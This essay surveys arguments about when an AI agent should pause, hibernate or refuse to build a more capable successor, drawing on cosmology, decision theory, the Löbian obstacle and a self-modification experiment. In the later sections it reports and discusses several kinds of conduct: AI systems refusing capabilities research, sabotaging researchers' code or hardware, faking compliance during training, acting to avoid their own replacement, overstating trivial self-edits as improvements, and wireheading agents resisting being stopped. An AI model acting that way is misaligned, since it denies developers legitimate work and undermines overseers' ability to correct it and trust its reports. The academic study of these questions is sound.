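If a calculation would take more than 26 months on today's machines, the researcher should wait until new machines could finish it in 26 months. After that, another month of waiting saves less than a month of computing. For a calculation that would take N months today, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. If it would take 41.2 months today, the researcher should wait a year and will still finish about three months sooner. If it would take a century, the researcher should wait just over eight years and will have the answer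 ten and a half years from now.

*Simulations* (2012) applies the same reasoning and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped just as the researcher left for a year at the beach, the 41.2-month calculation would finish 12 months late instead of three months early. Committing to the year away is worthwhile only if the chance that progress stops then is below about 21%.

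Waiting also depends on other people not waiting. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, recalls running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But the reader would have learned nothing in 1982 without writing and testing the code, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid to develop faster machines.

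The theorem prover has no single calculation to finish. If its goal were to do as much computing as possible by a fixed date, then by the same algebra it should buy its machines 26 months before that date. With a century available, it would hold its money for nearly 98 years, a plan that relies heavily on the trend continuing.

Even so, this argument supports saving money, not sleeping. The prover already owns some machines, and running them costs only electricity and wear. It should pause its growth by putting off the purchase, but keep working.

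### Ships that overtake each other

Starship crews face the same choice. At 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto's orbit, a voyage to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years. A faster ship could leave centuries later and arrive first. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, because a civilisation may keep postponing the voyage as long as each crew expects a later one to overtake it.

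Centauri Dreams quotes an example from Kennedy in which travel speeds double every century. A crew that waited 690 years could make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. By the rule for computers, the crew should leave slightly earlier, after about 638 years, when the trip would take 100/ln 2, or about 144, years. It would then arrive about 782 years from now. Later ships overtake any that leave before this date, and waiting longer only delays arrival. Kennedy concludes that fear of being overtaken is not a good reason to wait forever.

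The best departure date depends heavily on the rate of progress. Heller (2017) finds in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* that top speeds doubled about every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 probe. If that rate continued, the crew should wait about 137 years before leaving for Barnard's Star, and would arrive about 158 years after the wait began.

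But speeds cannot keep doubling, because nothing travels faster than light. Heller calculates that once a probe can reach about 20% of the speed of light, waiting for a faster one only delays arrival at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. At that speed, the journey would take about 22 years.

### Saving fuel, and Dyson's hibernation

Sleeping makes more sense if activity uses up something that would achieve more later. Suppose the prover runs on a fixed stock of fuel, and engineers keep increasing how much computing each unit of fuel can power. Every theorem it proves today uses fuel that could have proved several later. At its usual discount rate and hazard, the prover should save the fuel as long as efficiency doubles at least every 46 years, and wake when progress becomes slower than that.

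In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a strategy of this kind for life in the distant future. Freese and Kinney explain it in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. Dyson assumed that a living thing at temperature T thinks at a speed proportional to T and uses energy at a rate proportional to T². Halving its temperature therefore doubles the thinking it gets from each unit of energy.

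As a creature lowers its temperature T, the rate at which it can radiate waste heat falls as T³, faster than the rate at which it produces heat. Below a certain temperature, it would overheat if it never rested. Dyson proposed that it hibernate part of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept. If its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−p), where t is time and p is between 1/3 and 1/2, it can think without limit on a finite supply of energy.

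In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman object that the sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. If it breaks while nobody is awake to repair it, the sleeper never wakes. The same problem applies to any hibernating agent that depends on a sentry, although a few spare clocks would probably be enough for a century.

Krauss and Starkman also show that Dyson's scheme fails if a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, drives the expansion of the universe. Space then has a minimum temperature, and a creature that can't get colder than its surroundings will eventually run out of energy. Freese and Kinney find that the scheme can still work if the energy driving the expansion weakens fast enough. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied to Krauss and Starkman that the core of his argument still holds if life uses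 analog computers instead of digital ones.

### The aestivation hypothesis

Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that has a finite stock of energy and wants to do as much computing with it as possible. They suggest that it should aestivate, or sleep through a hot season, until the universe is much colder. Their proposal does not require life to last forever. They offer it as a possible answer to the Fermi question of why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

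The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At today's background temperature of about 3 K (three degrees above absolute zero), the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. A computer can avoid erasing bits during most of its work by making each step reversible. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory, so no civilisation can escape the limit entirely.

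The limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. The cooling stops at the minimum temperature that defeats Dyson's scheme.

| Time from now | Background temperature | Bits erased per joule, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 K | 1 |
| 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | About 3 × 10⁸ |
| 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10³⁰ |

A 10³⁰-fold gain would let a civilisation do more computing with the mass of the Earth alone than it could do today by burning the whole observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain to be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects cause more errors in stored data than heat does, so it may make sense to start computing once the universe has cooled to that temperature.

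The minimum temperature also prevents the endless waiting that can occur when a reward keeps growing faster than the discount rate. Once the universe stops cooling, the sleeper gains nothing by waiting longer, so that is a natural time to wake. It has little reason to wake sooner, because efficiency rises exponentially and energy spent early achieves far less than the same energy spent later.

Once awake, the civilisation should work slowly, because its own waste heat would warm it. For a civilisation of a given size, temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses. Using its energy 16 times more slowly would halve its temperature and so double the total computing it could do. A civilisation the size of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, might run on about as much power as a large power station produces today.

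### Goals, patience and control

Some of the hypothesis's assumptions are needed only to explain why we see no aliens. For example, some civilisations must have matured long before ours, and their sleep must be hard to detect. Whether sleeping is worthwhile depends on what a civilisation wants, how patient it is, and whether it can keep its resources while it sleeps.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that, for nearly any goal, the amount of computing a civilisation can do is a good measure of the value it can create. They apply this to happiness and knowledge, and even to goals of performing certain actions, since any act that makes a difference changes some information. They accept that if a civilisation could turn energy into value without computing, temperature would no longer matter.

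For hibernation to be rational, the agent's goal must also be large, and it must not matter when the agent achieves it. A civilisation that could achieve everything it wanted with today's resources would gain nothing from a 10³⁰-fold improvement. The theorem prover would also gain nothing from waiting if its owner needed the theorems within a lifetime.

The civilisation must also be very patient. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, a gain of a factor of 10³⁰ is an improvement of about one part in 20 billion a year. If the civilisation's discount rate and hazard rate add up to more than that, it should not wait for the full gain. The theorem prover's combined rate of 1.5% a year is about 300 million times this threshold.

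Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect such patience. Mature civilisations will have dealt with most threats to their survival, and only patient ones will undertake projects that last millions of years. Mature civilisations have probably also seen most of what the present universe has to offer, so they miss little by sleeping. Finally, a sleeper may reasonably discount by the time it experiences, and a trillion years of hibernation could feel like an instant. This last argument can bring δ close to 1, but it doesn't affect h, because machines can fail in any year, whether or not the sleeper experiences it.

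Backup copies can reduce the hazard. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system which keeps adding copies, even very slowly, has some chance of lasting forever, or at least until matter decays. Uncertainty about the hazard also favours waiting. Suppose the civilisation thinks its stores have a one-in-a-million chance of staying safe for the whole wait, and that otherwise it will lose everything. Waiting still multiplies its expected computing by 10²⁴. But this is a reason to wait only for an agent that values each additional computation as much as the last and is willing to bet everything on a tiny chance.

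Finally, the civilisation must coordinate its members and hold its territory. Its short-lived members might prefer to spend the energy now, and any group that woke early could waste what the others had saved. A single program would not have this coordination problem, provided its goals did not drift during the sleep. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic systems to guard against rivals and groups that wake early.

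### Expanding before sleeping

The civilisation in the hypothesis takes control of as much matter as it can use before it hibernates. Sleeping makes the energy it already holds more useful, because the universe cools in the meantime. Growing first makes sense because the expansion of the universe carries distant matter permanently out of reach, so anything it has not yet collected may be gone by the time it wakes.

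Postponing the expansion would also save very little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for an advanced civilisation. Ivliev argues that once civilisations have machines that can build and repair themselves away from their home planet, sending some to other stars takes so few resources and is so useful that at least one civilisation would do it.

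Waiting can matter more than growing. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation spreading at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster. Waiting until the universe cooled to 10⁻⁸ K would multiply the value of each joule by about 300 million. A civilisation that kept to its own supercluster and waited would therefore do far better than one that colonised everything within reach and used it at once.

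Sandberg and colleagues also mention that civilisations with limited goals might stay at home and wait, since a small amount of matter would eventually be enough. This is the closest the hypothesis comes to the theorem prover's plan to sleep before it grows. They consider waiting at home risky because an expanding civilisation might arrive during the sleep. Under the hypothesis, an agent that wants as much computing as possible should grow before it sleeps.

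### No need to wait for a colder sky

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, dispute the physics. Erasing a bit moves its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else rather than destroying it. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to move it into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assume these surroundings are the background radiation that fills space, so the energy needed falls as the radiation cools.

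However, the present universe also contains plenty of matter that could take the entropy. A civilisation that controls a hot body and a cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold body. This works until the two reach the same temperature. A system's negentropy is the difference between the most entropy it could have and the entropy it has. Bennett and colleagues show that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of information at any time, however warm the background is.

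Erasing bits in this way does not spoil the later opportunity, because the two bodies still contain the same total energy and the civilisation can still release their heat into a colder universe. Similarly, a household waiting for the local dump to lower its charges can keep producing rubbish and put it in its own empty bins.

According to Bennett and colleagues, Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed a store that could supply a great deal of energy but absorb almost no entropy, unlike most real matter. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation capable of reversible computing has no thermodynamic reason to hibernate before it controls all the matter it can reach and that matter has settled to a single temperature.

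After that, patience does pay. If R is the temperature of the civilisation's store divided by that of the background, the number of bits it can erase is

**N = (C / k ln 2) × (R − 1 − ln R)**

where C is the store's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Suppose R is 4. If the civilisation uses the difference at once, the expression in the second bracket is about 1.6. The store then stays at the same temperature as the background as both cool, so there is almost nothing more to gain. If it instead insulates the store and waits until the background is 100 times colder, R is 400 and the expression is about 393. Waiting has allowed it to erase about 240 times as many bits.

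Even then, the civilisation may have an alternative to sleeping. It could build a large container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and put its entropy there. Since it still controls the trapped radiation, it can reverse the process later. It can repeat this as long as it can find more matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues therefore argue that the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including parts that seem useless, rather than a reason to sleep.

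### What survives, and what a sleeper loses

According to the reply, sleep could still help at the very end, when a civilisation has used every temperature difference within its reach. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even this would hold in a more realistic model, because very thin radiation absorbs heat slowly and no insulation is perfect.

The reply assumes engines and computers that waste almost nothing, and a less capable agent might have a reason to wait sooner. If it lived on stored fuel and could only release its heat into space, it would be closer to the original model and would benefit from a colder universe. But the cosmic background cools by only about seven parts in a billion over a century, so this benefit could not justify the theorem prover's plan.

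Thermodynamics gives an agent a better reason to slow down than to stop. As Bennett and colleagues point out, faster computing creates more friction, so each operation produces less entropy if it takes longer. But if computing is very slow, more errors accumulate in the meantime. An agent that is short of negentropy but not hardware should therefore keep working at the speed that minimizes the combined loss per operation from friction and errors, which may be very low.

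A sleeper also loses resources while it waits, though Sandberg and colleagues think most of these losses are tolerable. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light during its life, and about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes. The expansion of the universe puts far more matter out of reach, because it permanently separates clusters of galaxies. They calculate that a civilisation could increase the mass of its supercluster more than two-thousandfold by bringing distant matter home first, although it would use up most of that matter as fuel for the journey.

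The figure for starlight is reassuring only if the sleeper can turn any kind of matter into energy. If it depends on nuclear fusion, the stars are burning its main fuel, hydrogen, which makes up most ordinary matter today but whose share will fall towards 20% over about a trillion years. Starlight that escapes into space also carries away negentropy the civilisation could have used.

A civilisation saving everything for later would therefore want to put out its stars, or at least collect their light, before hibernating. Sandberg and colleagues say that observations rule out large-scale efforts to do either. If any civilisations are hibernating among the stars that astronomers can see, they are wasting that energy.

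## Refusing to build a more capable successor

Cheaper computing would make doubling more worthwhile for the theorem prover, but only if the resulting program still had the goal of proving theorems. If it had a different goal, it would have twice the machines to pursue it with, and the prover might be unable to stop it. Many people have the same worry about building AI systems more capable than themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that AI systems would share this worry, and that most of those able to improve themselves would therefore hold off.

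### Why a successor might want something else

Salib takes as given the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals. Almost any capable agent has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue its maker's goals, is hard. The same argument applies when the maker is an AI. In one of Salib's examples, an AI system that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on, and destroys the old one when it tries to intervene.

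An agent has a reason not to build a successor if it recognizes that the successor might not share its goals and it does not yet know how to align the successor.

An AI system, unlike a person, could copy its own goal into its successor, but this doesn't help if the goal refers to the system itself. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself gains nothing from the paperclips its copy makes, and the two compete for the same metal. Salib expects most trained systems to have goals like this, because developers reward a system for what it does, not for whatever happens in the world.

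The agent could instead train the successor on the same score that its developers used to train it. But a system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied a high score during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so the system learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

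A system trained to make paperclips might come to care about bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to care about casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first system would regard it as a failure because it doesn't care about bending metal. Similarly, a theorem prover rewarded for correct proofs may come to care about short ones, while a successor with the same training might prefer proofs with few assumptions.

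Salib thinks misgeneralisation is likely by default. Many goals other than the intended one produce high scores in training, and concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Under current methods, a system's learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. The system could copy all the numbers but could not pick out its goals and put them into a different, better design.

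### The order in which abilities appear

Salib argues that whether an AI system pauses depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the risk in doing so, and align the improved version. He considers every order in which a system might acquire these abilities.

| Order of abilities | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses until it solves alignment |
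| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without ever pausing |
| Recognise, improve, align | Pauses from the start, until it solves alignment |
| Recognise, align, improve | Holds off from the start, then improves as soon as it is able to |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it is able to |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it is able to |

Salib considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order. To recognise the risk, a system only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs a great deal of expertise in machine learning. Alignment is probably harder still. There seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable and aligned one, so anyone looking for a way to build an aligned system would probably find ways to build capable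 but unaligned ones first.

People fit this pattern. Most can follow the argument that AI is risky, a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it.

Salib argues that the orders without a pause are less alarming than they look, because most of the conditions that would make them likely would also make the world safer. For example, if alignment were easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI. His argument does not cover a narrow tool that people use to improve AI and that does not understand its own goals. Such a tool would never recognise the risk, and Salib regards it as a serious danger.

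An agent that recognises a risk may still decide that it is worth taking. Suppose that staying at its present size is worth 10 to the theorem prover, a successor that keeps its goals is worth 20, and a successor with other goals is worth −30. If p is the chance that the goals change, building the successor is worth

**20(1 − p) − 30p = 20 − 50p**

This is more than 10 if p is below 20%. Salib gives good reasons to think that p is well above zero, but he does not estimate p, and the prover's decision depends on its value.

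Even a small p can justify a pause if the prover expects to solve alignment. If p is 10%, building the successor now is worth 15, and the prover should wait up to about 19 years for a reliable method of alignment. If p is 40%, building now is worth nothing, and the prover should wait up to about 46 years before settling for its present size. Both waiting times assume the prover's usual discount rate and hazard, and exclude the value of whatever it proves in the meantime.

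Like the case for reflection, this argument supports pausing growth but not hibernating, unless the agent expects others to publish a method that would work for its goals as well as theirs.

### When a cautious agent would grow anyway

Some kinds of growth carry little risk of changing an agent's goals. Faster processors run the same program more quickly. An agent could also make copies of itself that each complete one task and are then deleted, which gives them little time to become rivals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but argues that an AI system might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would be likely to notice. But speed could itself change a system's goals. A simulated human brain running very fast would experience the outside world as extremely slow, and its priorities might become quite different from the original person's.

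The theorem prover's plan is mostly of this safer kind, since it would double its machines and keep its program. Salib's argument applies fully only if the prover would also retrain itself to use the added machines. A backup of the old program would be useful only if something other than the successor controlled it, because a successor with new goals would have no reason to restore the old ones.

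A commenter on researcher David Manheim's 2025 post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suspects that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would find many safe ways to improve. It could choose its own study material, as people do. It could also examine and run its own code, which people cannot do with their brains. The methods that produced it have already produced one agent with its goals, so they might well produce others with similar goals. This last point is weaker than the rest, because goal misgeneralisation could cause the same methods to produce an agent with different goals.

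The agent may also solve alignment sooner than people expect. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post that makes much the same case as Salib, acknowledges that its argument doesn't rule out rapid improvement by an agent that has goals its makers did not intend but can align its own successors. Another commenter on Manheim's post points out that alignment might be only just beyond human ability, in which case a slightly more capable machine could manage it. Salib argues that if people pushed AI well past human level, the resulting systems would probably solve alignment before people did, and would use the solution for their own purposes.

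An agent that isn't yet capable enough to solve alignment might need a more capable successor to work out how to build one safely. As with growth it cannot undo, its best option may be to improve in small steps, starting with the safest changes and using each gain in ability to check the next change.

An agent that expects to be replaced may prefer to gamble on building a successor. Suppose the successor is equally likely to keep the prover's goals, which is worth 20, or to lose them, which is worth −10. Building it is worth 5 on average, so the prover should refuse if staying as it is would be worth 10. But if the prover's owner plans to replace it next month, staying may be worth only 2, and building the successor is the better choice. Commenters on Manheim's post expect early AI systems to be in roughly this position, since companies routinely retire old models. A company that promised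 to preserve retired models, or to keep running them, would make the gamble less attractive.

Finally, developers may improve a system even if it would rather they didn't. They already use current models to help build the next ones. Salib warns that if AI paused its own growth, people could waste the opportunity by pushing it past human level themselves. He also suggests that AI systems might resist this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. A system that wanted to pause its own growth could therefore be dangerous to the people around it.

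### Should AI systems refuse to help?

Salib predicts what AI systems will want, while Manheim argues that they should refuse any research on more advanced AI that is not devoted to safety. He writes largely for the AI systems of the near future, hoping to convince them.

Manheim argues that an AI system that helps build the next model is building its own replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard it when the replacement is ready. The company will try to give each new model goals that suit the company, but will probably fail, so the new model is unlikely to share the current model's goals either.

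A model might accept a more capable successor if it did not care about its own survival and thought that future AI systems would promote its values. Manheim replies that people could lose control of AI without any one system gaining it, and that unrestrained competition could leave AI systems almost as badly off as people. He also makes a point similar to Salib's about the order in which abilities develop. To direct research on its own, a system must understand the incentives of the systems it is designing, and it should therefore recognize that speeding up AI development is against its own interests.

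He admits that the argument may change nothing. Companies can keep retraining a model until it complies, or punish it for refusing, and a refusal achieves little if another model will do the work. A commenter adds that a reckless developer could force a reluctant system to work by using methods for preventing AI systems from secretly underperforming. Training may not completely remove a refusal, though, because a model that can tell training from real use may learn to comply only in training.

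Several people in the discussion report that the situation has come up in tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In one exercise, the AI systems all had unintended goals, and they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to control the result. In another, an American system refused to do further capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge of the laboratories, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Since people played the AI systems, the exercises are evidence only that refusal seems natural to people imagining themselves in that position.

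### The Löbian obstacle

Nobody yet knows how to align a successor reliably. Besides this practical difficulty, a mathematical one affects even an agent that knows exactly how its successor will reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent does something only if it can prove that the act is safe. It is considering building a successor that uses the same rules of proof, and it knows that the successor will also do only what it can prove is safe. The agent cannot check each of the successor's proofs in advance, because a more capable successor will find acts and proofs that the agent hasn't thought of. To approve the successor, the agent needs a general principle that whatever these rules prove is true.

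Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this principle. Under the theorem, any proof system that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can also prove S. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, such a system can prove that its proofs of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement.

To see why, let S be any statement, such as "this act is safe". Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true".

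1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
2. Suppose the system also trusts itself about S, so that if S is provable, S is true. It follows from step 1 that if L is provable, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 shows that S is true.

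The system has proved S using only the assumption that S is true if the system can prove it. If it made this assumption about every statement, it could prove that every act is safe, and also that 1 = 2.

A strong system can prove that certain weaker ones are reliable, so the agent could approve a successor that reasons by weaker rules. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond arithmetic, since standard logics of knowledge and belief lead to the same contradiction once agents can reason about themselves. It also presents two alternative logics that avoid the contradiction.

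Researchers have found other partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only particular conclusions, instead of trusting every future decision in advance. A program that rewrites itself could similarly protect some of its code from change. The theorem prover might let a successor rewrite the code that searches for proofs, but not the code that checks them and controls the machines. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some agents that rely on proof can approve similar successors if they can prove certain simple facts about their environment.

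An agent that acts on probabilities does not need a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. They sketch a proof that an agent maximising expected utility will not prefer to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy in advance and its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by assumption the two are equally good.

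Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because real agents cannot plan everything in advance and the proof doesn't involve trusting an agent whose choices are hard to predict. They also consider an agent that makes one choice at a time. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If each time it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and get only $5, so it could gain by modifying itself. To rule out such cases, they must assume that the agent coordinates well with itself, which they admit is a bold assumption.

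The Löbian obstacle is therefore a reason to refuse to build a successor only if the agent insists on certainty. An agent that weighs probabilities can accept a small risk, but it should consider how the risk accumulates. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the original goals, those goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. An agent could reasonably build one successor but object to a long series of them.

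### No perfect test for improvements

An agent could test each proposed change and accept only real improvements, instead of trusting its successor's reasoning. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can approve every improvement and nothing else. The proof covers any automatic test that compares a present program with a proposed one and always finishes with a verdict.

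Their proof uses a very simple definition of success. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose there is a perfect test, and the present program outputs 0, so that it scores 0. Now consider a new program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the test approves the new program, it outputs 0. It is then no improvement, so the test was wrong to approve it.
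- If the test rejects the new program, it outputs 1. It is then an improvement, so the test was wrong to reject it.

The test fails either way, so no perfect test exists. The new program needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their contribution is to apply it to systems that propose and approve changes to themselves.

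Several obvious remedies do not work. A test that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible. Hiding the test makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. Requiring the test only to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one, instead of judging every proposal correctly, does not help either. The proof does not apply to a test that consults a person, because a person is not a computer program of the kind it covers. However, the person might still judge incorrectly.

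The guarantee holds again if the agent limits what it tests. It can set a maximum running time for each program, consider a fixed number of proposals, and limit the time for producing each one. It then runs the present program and every proposal up to the time limit, and picks the first proposal that scores higher. The program that defeated the unlimited test now scores 0, because to do the opposite of the verdict it would have to run the whole test inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

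But this guarantees only a better score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise this score while making the program worse. Suppose the original program solves ten problems correctly, but none within the limit. After the first update, it solves one problem in time and eight too slowly, and it gets the last one wrong. Its score rises from 0 to 1, although it now solves only nine problems. After five such updates, the score is 5, but the program can no longer solve the other five problems at all. An agent can detect this loss by occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit. The theorem prover, for example, would occasionally check that it can still prove theorems that take weeks.

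An agent need not reject every change because of these results. No test can both accept every good change and reject every bad one, but a test can do either alone. A cautious agent could, for example, avoid bad changes by accepting only those that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting program of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. If its rules of proof are reliable, it never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that a change is an improvement, it may have to prove that the old program would run forever without producing an answer, and no system of proof can establish every true fact of that kind.

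The theorem therefore supports selective growth, in which the agent accepts the changes it can verify and postpones the rest until it has better evidence. How many good changes it misses depends on where the proposals come from. Most ordinary proposals, unlike the program in the proof, aren't designed to defeat the test. The danger is greater when the source of the proposals can learn to predict the test, because it may then produce changes that pass without being improvements.

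Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify changes that an agent should refuse even though they seem to help. For example, an agent that fits curves to data will fit its existing data better each time it allows itself a more complicated curve, so each change looks like an improvement. Without a limit, the curves will eventually fit anything, including random errors, and a good fit will no longer be a sign of good predictions. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the models it could reach by changing itself.

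One proposal is that an agent should accept a change only if it clearly improves results on separate data and keeps its models' flexibility below a cap that depends on how much data the agent has. Once the agent reaches the cap, it should wait for more data before making its models more flexible. It can still improve in other ways, for example by running the same models on faster machines.

### Six models that edited their own instructions

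*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) examined when existing AI models stop changing themselves. The models could edit only their system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model reads before a conversation. They could not change their training or the instructions their developers had already built in. This gave them no way to build a more capable successor, so the experiment could not show whether they would refuse to.

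Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tried it out in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. One instruction gave the model no goal and explicitly allowed it to stop at once. The other two were to make itself happier and to create a better version of itself. Stroganov ran each of the six models three times with each instruction, for 54 runs in total. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions.

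| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 2.8 |

Both Claude models always declared themselves finished, usually after a few versions, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Models stopped more often when the instruction gave no goal (15 of 18 runs) than when it was about happiness (nine of 18) or improvement (seven of 18). Grok-4 always stopped under the first two instructions and never when it had to improve itself, though those runs ended early for technical reasons. Each combination of model and instruction had only three runs, so small differences mean little. The models date from 2024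 and 2025, and newer models released since then may behave differently.

Each model had to judge for itself whether a change was an improvement. The Claude models tested most and rejected most of their drafts, while GPT-4o approved nearly everything. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the model never stopped. In one typical step, it announced a significant improvement but had mainly replaced adjectives and section titles, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Strictness does not fully explain the results, because Gemini-3 Pro rejected nearly half of its drafts and still rarely stopped.

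Claude Opus 4.5 typically explained that it had looked for faults in its prompt and found none that a change would fix. It stopped because it expected to gain nothing, whereas Salib's reason for stopping is fear of what the model might become. To test Salib's prediction, researchers would have to offer a model a change that clearly made it more capable but might also alter its goals.

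## Whether an agent would keep a pause and end it on time

The theorem prover's plan to hibernate consists of a few lines of its own code, which instruct it to stop, keep its machines in storage and restart in a hundred years. A program that can edit its instructions can also edit those lines. It might delete the pause within a year because something better came up, or postpone the restart whenever the date came near. Some safeguards against ending a pause too early make it more likely that the pause never ends.

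### A pause held as a means

The prover sleeps only because it expects to prove more theorems that way, so its pause lasts only while sleeping remains the best plan. Suppose that doubling now is worth 18 and the prover expects doubling in ten years to be worth 25. At its usual discount rate and hazard, waiting is worth about 21.5 today, so it goes to sleep. A year later, its sentry reports that doubling at the end of the decade will be worth only 20. Sleeping for nine more years is now worth about 17.5, less than the 18 from doubling now, so the prover should wake and double at once.

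The prover has done nothing wrong by its own standards, but if its owner was counting on a ten-year pause to test the design, the owner has lost nine of those years.

### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. At each step in the model, an agent acts in the world and also chooses the policy or goal it will have at the next step. It can always keep its present one. The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value a plan.

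| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later self to follow | What it might do to its pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present plan | Adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present plan, whatever it changes | Delete the restart rule by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever policy it has given itself | Keep the pause while it serves the goal |

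The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible score by adopting a goal that gives everything full marks. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with "return 1", so it no longer needs to win. If the theorem prover did this before going to sleep, it would have no reason to wake, since sleeping would score as well as proving theorems. It might instead stay awake, since Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

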